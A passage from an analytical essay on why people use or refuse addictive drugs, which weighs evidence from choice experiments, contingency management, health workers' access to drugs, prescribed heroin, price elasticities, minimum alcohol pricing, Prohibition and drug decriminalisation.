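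If people can stop for such ordinary reasons, it is less obvious why they spent years dependent. Heyman argues that a choice can be the best one available today and still be part of the worst long-run pattern. Suppose a sober day is worth 10 points and a day with the drug is worth 12, but each day of use in the past ten lowers the value of both by half a point. On any given day, using is worth 2 points more. After ten days of use, though, a day with the drug is worth 7 and a sober day only 5, while someone who never started still gets 10. Stopping means a few days at about 5 before things improve. On this account, addicted people do weigh the consequences of using, but over too short a period. They keep using because they compare only today's options, and would stop if they compared whole months.

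Other surveys also find high rates of recovery. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* reports that in later national surveys, 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted had no drug or alcohol problems in the past year. It contrasts these figures with an estimated relapse rate of 40% to 60% among treated patients, who tend to be the hardest cases. Surveys miss some people who never recover, because they have died or are hard to find, though Heyman thinks there are too few of them to change the overall pattern. Someone in remission may also still use the drug, but with fewer problems.

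Heyman's curves do not cover heroin, which seems harder to quit. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed a group of heroin-dependent Australians for 18 to 20 years. At the start, 98.7% had used heroin in the past month, and at the end 24.4% had. All of the decline came in the first 11 years, so the constant rate of quitting in Heyman's curves did not hold for this group. Those still using probably included many for whom neither the downsides of heroin nor their other values had been enough reason to quit. People with major depression had roughly twice the odds of recent use.

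### Offering money in place of drugs

Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, recruited regular crack cocaine users who were not trying to quit and had them live on a hospital ward during the experiments. Each morning, a participant smoked a sample dose while blindfolded so they could not see its size. Later that day, they chose several times between another dose of the same size and $5 in cash or a shopping voucher of the same value. They usually took the cocaine when the dose was large, but often took the reward when it was small. They gave up cocaine for cash more often than for vouchers. Hart has said that when he later offered $20, every crack and methamphetamine user in his studies chose the money, though they would not receive it until they left the hospital.

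Hart's participants knew what cocaine felt like and had already had some that day, so inexperience cannot explain why they turned it down. Their choices changed with the size of the dose and the payment, as the costs reading predicts. But they did not have to give up cocaine for good, and some may only have been postponing a dose, since $20 can buy crack later. Most rats passed up cocaine for sweet water in a similar choice, so Hart's result can be explained without anything like a commitment to family or work.

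Other experiments test whether users are choosing or merely repeating a habit. *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* describes studies in which people first chose between a drug and another reward. The researchers then made the drug less attractive, for example by letting people have their fill of it or showing them health warnings. Participants then chose again without receiving anything, so they could not learn from a disappointing dose. A purely model-free learner would have kept choosing the drug as often as before, but the participants chose it less often. People with more severe dependence were no less responsive to the change in the four studies that tested for this. Even dependent users therefore seem to do some planning, at least in a laboratory.

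Clinics have used payments to treat addiction, an approach called contingency management. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* describes how Stephen Higgins and his colleagues gave cocaine users incentives to stay off the drug and taught them about its effects. These patients stayed abstinent significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme.

In Higgins's scheme, patients gave urine samples three times a week and earned vouchers for goods. The first clean sample was worth $2.50, and each further one in a row was worth $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three. A patient who stayed clean for all 36 tests over 12 weeks earned

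36 × 2.50 + 1.25 × (0 + 1 + … + 35) + 12 × 10 = $997.50

Using cocaine reset the payment to $2.50. The 21st clean sample in a row was worth $27.50, so a single lapse could be expensive. In a trial that Higgins and colleagues published in 1994, all 40 patients received the same counselling and half also received vouchers. Those with vouchers stayed abstinent for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, compared with 6.0 weeks for the rest.

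A $27.50 voucher could work where the threat of losing a job or a marriage had not, perhaps because the voucher is certain and arrives within days, while those losses are uncertain and may be months away. This is what we would expect if, as Heyman argues, users compare options over too short a period. The patients had also come to the clinic because they wanted to stop, so the vouchers may have helped them act on values they already had. That would not explain the choices of Hart's participants.

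A person who was abstaining only for the payments would be expected to return to cocaine when the payments end. In 2021, Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials that tested patients for drugs up to a year after treatment. Patients who had received incentives still had about 1.2 times the odds of being abstinent as patients who had received other treatments. This small advantage suggests that many patients had been abstaining mainly for the payments. Some advantage remained, though, perhaps because some patients had used the months without cocaine to rebuild parts of their lives that they did not want to lose.

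## Addiction among people whose work or treatment gives them drugs

Anesthesiologists, unlike most people who have never tried heroin, have a reliable supply of similar drugs. They give patients fentanyl and other strong opioids on most working days, and the drugs are pure and free. If lack of access were all that kept people from opioid addiction, a large share of these doctors would be addicted.

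### Anesthesiologists during and after training

Warner, Berge and colleagues (2013), in *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009*, studied 44,612 doctors who began training in anesthesiology in the United States during those years. They searched the records of the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies anesthesiologists and receives a report on every trainee twice a year. They also checked the disciplinary decisions of state medical boards and the causes of death of trainees who died before finishing. They found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 of the doctors, or 0.86%.

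The records listed the substance in 242 of these cases. Intravenous opioids, mostly fentanyl, were involved in 57% of them, alcohol in 35%, and marijuana or cocaine in 21%. Many residents used more than one. Only 15% of the 384 residents had a documented history of such problems before residency.

Half of the residents whose dates were on record first used the substance more than 29 months after starting training. The first year usually involves little anesthesia, so many of those who used opioids had probably handled them for over a year before taking any. This fits Byrnes's account, because a doctor who gives fentanyl to someone else gets no reward from the drug.

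The median time from first use to detection was 4 months. Tolerance to injected opioids builds fast, and OpenAnesthesia's *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesia Providers* reports that an addicted doctor may need 1,000 micrograms of fentanyl in one injection just to relieve withdrawal, at least ten times a common dose for a patient. But the 4-month median covers only residents whose use was detected. Someone who tried fentanyl twice and stopped would not appear in these records, so we cannot use them to estimate how many of the doctors who try it become addicted.

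Twenty-eight residents died during training, all from causes related to substance use. The board had known of a possible problem in only two of them. Warner and colleagues estimate that 43% of the 310 residents who survived a first episode detected during training would relapse at least once within 30 years. Ninety-one did relapse, and for 12 of them death was the first sign of relapse.

The same researchers later followed 44,736 anesthesiologists who had finished training without a known substance use disorder. They estimated that 1.6% would develop one over the next 30 years. They found 601 cases, and 19% of those doctors had died of a cause related to substance use. Opioids were again the most common substance, involved in 55% of the cases with a recorded substance.

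### How much the counts miss

Both counts are lower bounds. Programme directors knew of 110 of the residents' disorders during training but did not report them as such to the board. The researchers could identify a case after training only if the doctor died of it or someone notified the board, usually because a state had acted against the doctor's licence. The counts would miss an anesthesiologist who drank heavily at home for thirty years and never got into trouble.

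For this reason we can't compare these figures with rates from surveys, which cover people's behaviour whether or not it has had consequences. In one national survey, a screening questionnaire identified alcohol abuse or dependence in about 15% of American physicians and about 18% of the anesthesiologists. The rate for anesthesiologists is roughly ten times the career estimate of 1.6% for all substances together. Most of the gap between that 1.6% and the 15.3% of Americans with a substance use disorder in the household survey could likewise come from the difference in method.

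We also can't tell from these counts whether anesthesiologists have more trouble with drugs than other doctors, because nobody has published comparable records for surgeons or paediatricians. Other evidence is mixed. Between 1979 and 1995, anesthesiologists died of drug-related causes almost three times as often as internists. But injected fentanyl kills more readily than most of the drugs an internist would take, so the death rates could differ even if the same share of each specialty used drugs. In an anonymous survey of 5,426 physicians, anesthesiologists stood out only for their use of strong opioids, while psychiatrists and emergency physicians reported the most abuse and dependence.

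The next table shows the rates if the true number of cases is three or ten times the recorded number. The whole-career figures combine the 0.86% from training with the 1.6% from the following 30 years. Opioids of any kind were involved in 62% of the training cases with a known substance and 55% of the later ones. The last row assumes that the unrecorded cases involve the same mix of drugs.

| Share of anesthesiologists with a disorder | As recorded | Three times as many | Ten times as many |
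|---|---|---|---|
| Any substance, during training | 0.9% | 2.6% | 8.6% |
| Any substance, training and 30 years after | 2.4% | 7.3% | 24% |
| Opioids, training and 30 years after | 1.4% | 4.2% | 14% |

Even if the records miss nine cases out of ten, about 86 in 100 anesthesiologists would handle opioids for an entire career without developing an opioid use disorder. Tenfold undercounting is plausible for alcohol but less so for injected opioids, because a doctor who injects fentanyl at work runs a high risk of being caught or dying. The table leaves out doctors who occasionally take an opioid but never develop a disorder, and nobody knows how many there are.

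### Nurses, pharmacists and access at work

Some health workers can get drugs more easily than their colleagues, which allows a comparison within one profession. In *Prescription-Type Drug Misuse and Workplace Access Among Nurses*, Trinkoff, Storr and Wall (1999) surveyed nurses anonymously about how available such drugs were at work, how often they administered them and how strictly the workplace controlled them. Nurses with very easy access had 4.18 times the odds of having misused these drugs compared with nurses who had poor access. If 5% of nurses with poor access misused them, about 18% of those with very easy access would have done so, though the survey's margin of error would allow anything from 8% to 35%.

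A newer survey suggests that this extra misuse may not lead to much extra addiction. Trinkoff and Baek (2024), in *Nurse Substance Use*, surveyed 1,170 American nurses in 2020 and 2021. In the past year, 9.9% had misused a prescription-type drug, compared with 5.9% of the general population. But 6.6% screened positive for a possible substance use disorder, slightly below the general population's 7.4%. Prescription misuse was most common among nurses in home care and hospices, at 19%, according to an abstract from the same survey, *The prevalence of substance use and substance use problems*. These nurses often handle strong painkillers in patients' homes, with no colleague watching.

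The similar rates of disorder are weaker evidence than they seem. Fewer than a third of the nurses replied, and those with a drug problem had good reason not to. Nurses are also mostly women in steady work, who would be expected to have less addiction than the general population. Access to drugs might therefore have raised their rate from below average to about average.

It is also unclear how far access causes misuse. Nurses who take drugs from the ward learn how easy it is, so misuse may lead them to report easy access. Access also seems to encourage people to take medicines that give no pleasure. In *Workplace access, burnout, and prescription drug misuse among Korean hospital nurses*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) asked 1,142 nurses which prescription products they had used without a prescription in the past year. The list included antibiotics and intravenous drips of glucose or salt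 solution.

| Product | Nurses who had used it without a prescription | Odds of use if "very easy" to obtain, compared with "very difficult" |
|---|---|---|
| Drips (glucose, saline and similar) | 26.8% | 9.9 times |
| Pain relievers | 44.2% | 4.7 times |
| Antibiotics | 13.5% | 3.2 times |

The strongest link in the table is between nurses feeling burnt out and having given themselves a drip of sugar and salt water. Much of what these surveys count as misuse is probably exhausted or sick people treating themselves with whatever is available, so a high rate of it is poor evidence that people seek reward when they can easily get it.

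Doctors show a similar pattern. *Prevalence of Substance Use Among US Physicians* (Hughes, Brandenburg and colleagues, 1992) compared a national sample of 9,600 doctors with people of the same age and sex. The doctors were less likely to have used cigarettes, marijuana, cocaine or heroin in the past year, but more likely to have used alcohol, tranquillisers and the weaker opioids. They took prescription drugs mainly to treat themselves, and alcohol and illicit drugs mainly for recreation.

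Pharmacists have access to a wider range of drugs than almost anyone. In past surveys, about one in five said they had misused a prescription drug at some point. Some of their workplaces seem to have attached little stigma to misuse. Drug Topics' *Pharmacy culture condones R.Ph. self-medication* describes a survey of 1,016 pharmacists by a researcher named Dabney. In it, 30% approved of self-medication and 42% had seen a co-worker use potentially addictive medicines illicitly. Several pharmacists may have seen the same co-worker, so the second figure doesn't measure how many used drugs. Dabney compared some of this drug-taking to the way other employees take home pens and paper.

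Not every study finds that access matters. Kenna and Lewis (2008), in *Risk factors for alcohol and other drug use by healthcare professionals*, surveyed 479 dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physicians in one American state and asked how easily they could have obtained controlled drugs. Access did not help predict who used alcohol or drugs, whereas drinking habits, receiving offers and knowing other people who used did. But the outcome combined drugs with alcohol, which is sold in shops, so the study could easily have missed an effect of access on opioid use.

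All of these surveys rely on people to admit to something that could get them fired. Edvardsen, Karinen and colleagues (2014), in *Use of alcohol and drugs among health professionals in Norway*, instead collected saliva, which reveals most drugs taken in the previous day or two. Of 933 staff approached at three hospitals and four hospital pharmacies, 98% took part. None of the 907 samples contained fentanyl or oxycodone, so statisticians would put the true share at no more than about 3/907, or 0.3%. Opioids of any kind appeared in 1.0% of samples, and zopiclone, a sleeping pill, accounted for half of all samples that tested positive for any drug.

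The Norwegian sample included cleaners and secretaries. Staff knew they would be tested at some point in the next few months, so a few may have been careful. Of the pharmacy workers, who spend all day among medicines, 2.7% tested positive for a medicinal drug, compared with 8.2% of the hospital workers. Of the study's results, this one fits least well with the idea that access drives use.

Overdose rates in Taiwan do not closely match access to drugs either. *Nurses have a four-fold risk for overdose of sedatives, hypnotics, and antipsychotics* compares 110,379 nurses with other health workers and the public. After adjustment for insomnia, depression and similar conditions, nurses' overall risk did not differ significantly from the public's, although the risk for nurses under 35 was somewhat higher. Other health workers' odds of overdose were about a quarter of the public's.

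The evidence suggests that access affects health workers' choice of drug more than their rate of serious problems. Doctors use less cocaine and more codeine than other people, and addicted anesthesiologists tend to inject the drugs they give their patients. In *Workplace interventions for Finnish nurses*, about three-quarters of 171 nurses disciplined over substance use had taken medicines and about half had used alcohol. However, a nurse who takes medicines from the ward is also easier to discipline than one who drinks at home. If some of these people would have drunk too much without access to medicines, access changed which drug they used but did not cause their addiction. Nobody has followed similar people with and without access for long enough to find out.

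### Propofol and the locked cupboard

Propofol is an anesthetic that puts patients to sleep within a minute. In smaller amounts it produces a brief high, which the anesthesiologist Paul Wischmeyer told ABC News is unlike that of any other drug. Hospitals have long locked up opioids and counted every dose, but for years many did neither with propofol. ABC News' *More Medical Professionals Abusing Propofol* noted that it was not a federally controlled substance in the United States.

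*A survey of propofol abuse in academic anesthesia programs* (Wischmeyer et al., 2007) received replies from all 126 academic anesthesiology programmes in the United States. Of these, 71% had no established system for controlling or monitoring propofol. Abuse was more common in programmes without such controls, although the link barely reached statistical significance. Over ten years, departments knew of about 10 cases of propofol abuse per 10,000 anesthesia providers.

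Seven of the 25 known abusers died, and every death occurred at a centre without pharmacy accounting. This sounds like strong evidence for locking the cupboard, but most programmes had no such accounting anyway. If the seven deaths occurred at seven different programmes, and control made no difference, the chance that all seven programmes would lack it is

0.71⁷ ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. If some deaths occurred at the same programme, the chance is higher still.

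The low rate is more informative. These workers could get propofol for free, and in most programmes nobody would have noticed a missing vial. About one worker in 1,000 is known to have abused it in a decade. Even if the true number were ten times higher, 99 in 100 would have left it alone. If people refuse drugs because of the consequences, the obvious explanation is that propofol is very dangerous to take alone, and its high lasts only minutes. According to the CSA Bulletin, a magazine for Californian anesthesiologists, a slightly larger dose causes abrupt loss of consciousness, so users easily lose control of it. Death was the first sign of the problem in just over half of the 88 published reports of propofol diversion that OpenAnesthesia summarises.

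Attempts to restrict access to other drugs have had unclear effects. Duke Health's *Anesthesiologists’ Substance Abuse Constant Despite Efforts* describes a survey of more than 100 academic centres, which found abuse among 1.0% of faculty and 1.6% of residents. The rate had not changed even though hospitals had tightened control of operating-room drugs and taught staff more about addiction. Warner and colleagues found fewer cases among residents between 1996 and 2002, and thought that controls and education might have helped. But the rate then rose to its highest level, 2.87 cases per 1,000 residents a year. *The opioid epidemic and the current prevalence of substance use disorder* (2018) suggests that the rise may reflect the spread of opioid addiction in the population young doctors come from. If so, residents' lives before they began working in operating rooms may affect their risk more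 than how tightly the hospital controls fentanyl.

### Why health workers might refuse a free drug

Health workers with easy access to a drug don't have to pay for it or search for it, but they have more to lose than most people if they start using it. Of the residents whose disorder was discovered and who survived the first episode, only 56% ever completed an anesthesiology residency. Among anesthesiologists whose disorder was discovered after training, 29% lost their medical licence and another 40% had it restricted.

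The reward-seeking planner from the earlier example valued a year of drug use at −38 points, after subtracting 20 for the price of the drug and 10 for the risk of a conviction. Suppose the planner becomes an anesthesiologist. The drug is now free, but there is a 50% chance of losing a career worth 200 points, which lowers the plan's value by 100:

−38 + 20 + 10 − 100 = −108

Free access to fentanyl makes drug use a much worse plan, so even a doctor who wanted only pleasure could avoid the drug for thirty years. The abstinence of most anesthesiologists is therefore what we would expect if people refuse drugs because of the consequences, and it is not the test of easy access it first seemed to be.

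Health workers are also unrepresentative of the general population. Someone already addicted at 20 would have struggled to get through medical school, and those who do get through have often treated overdoses, which may deter them from using drugs. Their knowledge could also make misuse more likely, since doctors and nurses know how to choose a dose and keep a needle clean. Trinkoff and colleagues found that nurses who knew more about controlled drugs were more likely to misuse them.

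Doctors' values would also explain the abstinence well. Many doctors care about their patients and would hate to treat them while impaired, even if their own licence were not at risk. We can't separate this concern from fear of discovery, because an anesthesiologist who takes fentanyl endangers both patients and career.

Relapse is harder to explain as a weighing of consequences. The doctors who relapsed had already faced discovery and often treatment, and many had fought to get back into the profession, so they knew the likely consequences better than any beginner. Yet an estimated 43% of the former residents would relapse within 30 years. They may have been more vulnerable than their colleagues from the start, but relapse would also be expected if taking the drug had changed what they wanted, as in Byrnes's account. Nearly half of those who relapsed used at least one of the same substances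 as before, although many others switched to different ones.

### Heroin on prescription

In 1994, Switzerland began offering pharmaceutical heroin to people who were addicted to street heroin and had not benefited from other treatment. Several other countries have since tried it. Patients receive pure heroin from a clinic at little or no cost, so they no longer have to find the money, deal with criminals or guess what the drug contains. For them, the clinic removes several of the drawbacks that deter other people from using heroin.

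At the Basel clinic described in *Effects of cortisol administration on craving in heroin addicts*, patients receive heroin twice a day, along with medical care, weekly support sessions and help from social workers. The 29 patients studied took an average of 396 milligrams a day. In *Reduction in Cerebral Perfusion after Heroin Administration*, 15 Swiss patients took an average of 346 milligrams after about seven years in treatment. A doctor might give someone with no tolerance 5 to 10 milligrams at a time for severe pain, so these patients' daily dose could be many times the amount that would kill such a person.

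Seven of the 15 had jobs. This was a small group whom researchers had chosen for a brain-scanning experiment, but larger studies also found that patients could work. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* reports on the original Swiss evaluation of more than 1,000 long-term users:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In permanent employment | 14% | 32% |
| Unemployed | 44% | 20% |
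| Shoplifting | 35% | 16.1% |

No patient died of an overdose of the prescribed drugs, and many got back in touch with family and friends who had cut them off. But the evaluation compared patients with their own past, and people tend to enter treatment when their lives are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The social workers presumably helped too. Employment rose only from 4.4% to 10.6% in a German trial, according to *New Approaches in Drug Dependence*.

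More patients worked once they had a free supply of heroin than before. If heroin were so rewarding that nothing else could compete with it, they would have had no reason to look for a job. The increase supports the costs reading's claim that much of the damage from heroin comes from its price and illegality, both of which can be removed. It also suggests that these patients still cared about work and family after many years of dependence, as the values reading would predict, and could act on this once they no longer spent the day looking for heroin. However, about two-thirds of the Swiss patients still had no permanent job, so free heroin and social support fell far short of restoring an ordinary working life for everyone.

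Doctors at the clinics control the doses, so a patient who wants more heroin can't simply take it, as the rats in Bozarth and Wise's experiment could by pressing a lever. We therefore can't infer from a stable 350 milligrams a day how much these patients would take if they had unlimited access.

Many patients leave treatment that supplies them with opioids. The German trial enrolled 1,032 people in seven cities and assigned them to heroin or methadone, a longer-acting opioid that prevents withdrawal with much less of a high. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* reports that 67% of the heroin group were still in treatment after 12 months, so about a third had given up a legal supply of the drug they were addicted to. Christian Haasen and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported in 2007 that only about 40% of the methadone group stayed, partly because some patients who had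 hoped for heroin never started. Reviews from the 1990s found that between 30% and 70% of methadone patients left within two years.

Some patients who leave a heroin clinic move to methadone or stop altogether, but others go back to street heroin or to prison, so leaving does not always mean giving up heroin. Staying is also ambiguous, because a patient may want the pleasure or may only want to avoid withdrawal.

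Some patients clearly take opioids for the pleasure. *Nasal administration of diacetylmorphine improved the adherence in a patient* (Meyer, Westenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a 29-year-old Swiss man with a severe opioid use disorder. His doctors had previously prescribed slow-release morphine tablets, and several attempts at treatment had failed. He did better on nasal heroin, which acts faster than a tablet. Swiss clinics normally offer heroin as tablets or injections, and Meyer and colleagues point out that neither suits patients who crave the rush but cannot inject or prefer to sniff. A slow-release tablet would be enough for these patients if they only wanted to avoid withdrawal.

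Some patients who receive free heroin still use other drugs. Seven of the 15 patients in the brain-scanning study also used cocaine, and all 15 smoked. They had been dependent on heroin for an average of about 20 years before the scans. Clinics admit only people who are already dependent, so we can't use even the best results from heroin treatment to estimate how many people who have never tried heroin would start if they could get it on the same terms.

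## What prices and laws do to consumption

A change in a drug's price or legal status, unlike a heroin clinic, affects everyone, including people who have never used the drug. Governments have made many such changes, and economists have measured how much consumption rose or fell each time.

### Price elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage change in consumption that goes with a 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts consumption by about 5%. Economists call demand elastic if consumption changes by a larger percentage than the price, and inelastic if it changes by less.

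This multiplication works only for small price changes. For large ones, the result depends on how elasticity varies with price. If it stays at −0.5 throughout, consumption is proportional to P^(−0.5), where P is the price as a fraction of today's. Halving the price then multiplies consumption by 0.5^(−0.5) ≈ 1.41, and cutting the price to a tenth multiplies consumption by 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2.

At a price of zero, the same formula gives infinite consumption, which is impossible, since even a person with unlimited free beer eventually passes out. A demand curve in the form of a straight line can have the same elasticity at today's price and give a very different answer at zero:

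| Price | Consumption if elasticity is always −0.5 | Consumption on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 100 | 100 |
| 10% lower | 105.4 | 105 |
| Half | 141 | 125 |
| One tenth | 316 | 145 |
| Zero | infinite | 150 |

Most price changes that economists study are small, and the two curves are almost identical at 10% below today's price. We therefore can't use an elasticity estimated from such changes to predict what people would do if a drug were free.

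*Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products* reviews twelve studies in which people stated how much cannabis they would buy at a range of prices, including zero. In one of these, by Amlung and MacKillop, demand for free illegal cannabis was about 9 grams. Demand was therefore limited even when the drug was free, but the offer was hypothetical, and the participants already used cannabis, so their answers don't show how much non-users would take.

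An elasticity also doesn't show whether existing users took more of a drug or abstainers started using it. Suppose 20 people in a town of 100 each take 10 doses a month, and the total rises from 200 doses to 282 when the price halves. The original 20 may have increased to about 14 doses each, or they may have carried on as before while eight other people took up the drug. The elasticity is −0.5 in both cases.

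Payne, Manning and colleagues (2020), in *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, distinguish between how the number of users responds to price, called participation elasticity, and how the amount each user takes responds. For small price changes, the two elasticities add up to the elasticity of total consumption. Participation elasticity is more relevant to the dispute about refusal, but it doesn't measure refusal alone, because a lower price can raise the number of users by keeping existing users from quitting as well as by attracting new ones.

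### Alcohol prices

The evidence is best for alcohol. *Effects of Beverage Alcohol Price and Tax Levels on Drinking* (Wagenaar, Salois and Komro, 2009) gathered 1,003 estimates from 112 studies. Most of the studies were by economists who compared places or years with different prices or taxes. The average elasticity was −0.46 for beer, −0.69 for wine, −0.80 for spirits and −0.51 for alcohol overall.

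These averages are probably too large because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. Nelson (2013), in *Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities*, corrected for this and for outlying results, and found elasticities for individual drinks 28–29% smaller than the usual averages. The same correction would reduce the figure for beer from −0.46 to about −0.33. However, Xu and Chaloupka (2011), in *The Effects of Prices on Alcohol Use and its Consequences*, conclude that drinkers respond more to price in the long run than in the short run.

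Ten estimates for heavy drinking averaged only −0.28. A smaller percentage cut can still remove more alcohol. If that figure applied to the number of drinks, a 10% price rise would cut a heavy drinker's 50 drinks a week by 1.4, while someone who has five a week and responds at the general rate would cut about a quarter of a drink.

The evidence is less clear for the very heaviest drinkers. *Environmental and Contextual Considerations* cites a study in which everyone except the top 5% of drinkers drank less when prices rose. But when Illinois raised its alcohol taxes in 2009, by 21% for beer and 90% for wine and spirits, heavy-drinking households bought 6.4% less pure alcohol relative to other states, according to *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies on Reducing Alcoholic Beverage Consumption*. Shop prices rose by much less than those tax percentages because tax is only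 part of the price.

Both readings are consistent with a weak response from heavy drinkers. Thousands of rewarded drinks may have given alcohol a high learned value, as Byrnes's account would predict. Cutting down is also harder for dependent drinkers than for anyone else, because it brings on withdrawal.

### Heroin and other illegal drugs

Illegal drugs have no price tags or sales records, so estimates of their price elasticity vary more. Gallet (2014), in *Can Price Get the Monkey Off Our Back?*, analysed 462 estimates and found an average of −0.33 across all drugs, with marijuana users responding less to price than users of cocaine or heroin. Payne and colleagues later arrived at about −0.9 from 35 studies, many of which Gallet had also used. They attribute the gap to the fact that roughly half of Gallet's studies measured whether people use a drug at all, which usually responds less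 to price, while their own analysis included only studies of how much users take.

The average price elasticity of demand for heroin was −0.94 across the studies, but individual estimates ranged from −0.22 to −2.11. Australian users appeared far more sensitive to price than American users, at −1.92 against −0.79. However, both Australian studies asked users about hypothetical prices, so the gap may be due more to the methods than to the countries.

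*The Price Elasticity of Demand for Heroin* (Olmstead et al., 2015) tested whether two ways of measuring elasticity give the same result in the same people. The researchers recorded what 120 regular heroin users paid and how much they bought each day, and also asked them in a laboratory how much they would buy at imaginary prices. Both methods gave an elasticity of about −0.80.

When the price rises 10%, a regular user therefore buys about 7% or 8% less, which rules out the idea that addicted people must have a fixed amount at any price. It is weaker evidence that they weigh costs against benefits, because someone who spends every dollar they can find on heroin also gets less for the same money when the price rises. That person's elasticity is exactly −1, which is close to −0.80.

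All 120 were already regular users. Saffer and Chaloupka, in *The Demand for Illicit Drugs*, instead studied whether people used drugs at all. They linked the answers of 49,802 people in the US household survey to price data from the Drug Enforcement Administration, and estimated a participation elasticity for heroin of −0.80 to −0.90, so a 10% lower price would go with 8% to 9% more users. The survey misses many heroin users. Dealers may also charge less where they have more customers, which would make price seem more important than it is.

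So few people use heroin that a 9% increase in users would be a tiny share of the population. About 581,000 Americans used it in 2025. With an elasticity of −0.85, a 10% price cut would add roughly 50,000 users, or about one person in 6,000. If the elasticity stayed constant, a tenfold fall in price would multiply the number of users by 10^0.85 ≈ 7.1, to about 4.1 million. That would be a public health catastrophe, but more than 98% of people aged 12 or older would still not be using heroin.

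This doesn't establish the values reading, because the last step applies the estimate to prices far outside the range it came from. Of two people who have never used heroin, one might try it at half today's price and the other might refuse it even as a gift. Both would still abstain after a 10% price cut, so data on small price changes can't distinguish them. Such data show that price restrains people who are nearly willing to use a drug. They don't measure how many of the rest would refuse it even as a gift, which is what the two readings disagree about.

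### Scotland's minimum price

In May 2018, Scotland banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50 pence a unit (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). The rule mainly affected strong cider and cheap supermarket spirits, which the heaviest drinkers tend to buy. Researchers estimated that it reduced alcohol sales by 3% over the next three years.

In *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023) compared monthly deaths wholly due to alcohol in Scotland before it introduced a minimum price and for 32 months afterwards, using England, which had no minimum price, as a control. They estimated that the policy reduced these deaths by 13.4%, or 156 a year, with an uncertainty range of about 8% to 18%. Hospital admissions fell by 4.1%, which could have been chance. The reduction in deaths was concentrated in the poorest 40% of areas.

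A 3% fall in sales could produce a 13% fall in deaths if the people at greatest risk cut down most. Some evidence supports this, since households that had bought the most alcohol reduced their purchases more than others. But Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people*, found no sign of such a reduction among patients in treatment for drinking. They interviewed 706 patients in Scotland and northern England over three rounds, with different people in each. The share of Scottish patients who paid an average of less than 50p a unit fell from 60.6% to 6.3% within months. The Scottish patients' drinking fell from 188 units a week to 168, then rose to 192, with no significant difference from the English patients.

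The two results conflict less than they seem to. The average price the Scottish patients paid rose from 49p to 60p. With the price elasticity of −0.28 that Wagenaar and colleagues report for heavy drinking, this increase should reduce consumption by about 5.5%, and the study was too small to detect a fall of much less than 20%. Patients are also a poor sample for measuring how heavy drinkers respond to price, because those who cut down when the price rises may never need treatment.

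More recently, deaths specifically due to alcohol fell by 3% in 2025 to 1,152, the lowest number since 2019, according to the Scottish Government's *Alcohol-specific deaths*. The campaign group SHAAP notes in *Scottish Health Action on Alcohol Problems welcomes fall in alcohol deaths* (2026) that 2025 was the first full year of a higher minimum price, 65p. Without a comparison with England, we don't know whether the higher price caused the fall.

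Wales raised its minimum price for a unit of alcohol from 50p to 65p on 1 October 2026, but the increase may do little more than undo inflation. The Welsh Government's *Alcohol price rules change in Wales to help save lives* (2026) puts the real value of the old minimum at 39p in 2020 prices. On the same basis, 65p is worth about 51p.

### Drinking under Prohibition

From 1920 to 1933, the United States banned making, transporting and selling alcohol, but not drinking it. Bootleggers did not report their sales, so *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) infers consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. It estimates that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

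Price alone could account for the later level. At a constant elasticity of −0.5, consumption falls to 65% of its old level when the price rises to about 2.4 times what it was, and a price rise of that size seems plausible on a black market. A fall to 30% would require prices about eleven times as high. Smugglers and illegal distillers needed time to organise, so many drinkers may have been unable to find alcohol in the first years.

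Miron later became more doubtful, concluding in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999) that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He considers whether drinkers were insensitive to price, whether the ban made alcohol more attractive by forbidding it, and whether it failed to raise prices much, and he finds some support for the last explanation. In *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, Dills and Miron (2003) found that state bans had hardly affected deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes.

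However, cirrhosis statistics mostly reflect heavy drinking, and heavy drinkers were the least likely to stop. A million light drinkers could have given up an occasional glass of beer in 1920 without preventing a single death from liver disease.

Miron and Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in Prohibition's last years, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. If legal and practical obstacles had been the main restraint, drinking should have jumped as soon as they disappeared. Poverty may be the whole explanation, since many Americans in 1933 couldn't afford to drink more. But we would also expect a slow rise if many younger adults had never acquired a taste for alcohol and only gradually came to value it by drinking.

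### Decriminalisation in Portugal and Oregon

Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for possessing a small amount of a drug, but selling it remains a crime. Users still have to find a dealer, pay a black-market price and guess what they are buying. The reward-seeking planner described earlier refused the drug even when the legal risk alone was removed, so neither reading predicts a large increase in use.

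Portugal decriminalised possession of all drugs in July 2001. Police refer people caught with up to about ten days' supply to a local panel, which can impose a fine or recommend treatment. Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens reported in 2010 that the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used an illicit drug in the past year was 3.4% in 2001 and 3.7% in 2007. The share who had ever used one rose from 7.8% to 12.0%. Lifetime use can rise even if people are no more likely to start, as older people who grew up with few drugs around them pass the survey's age limit.

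Heroin injecting and HIV infections fell over the same period. Portugal was also expanding treatment, so these declines can't be attributed to the change in the law alone. But the large increase in new users that opponents had feared did not happen.

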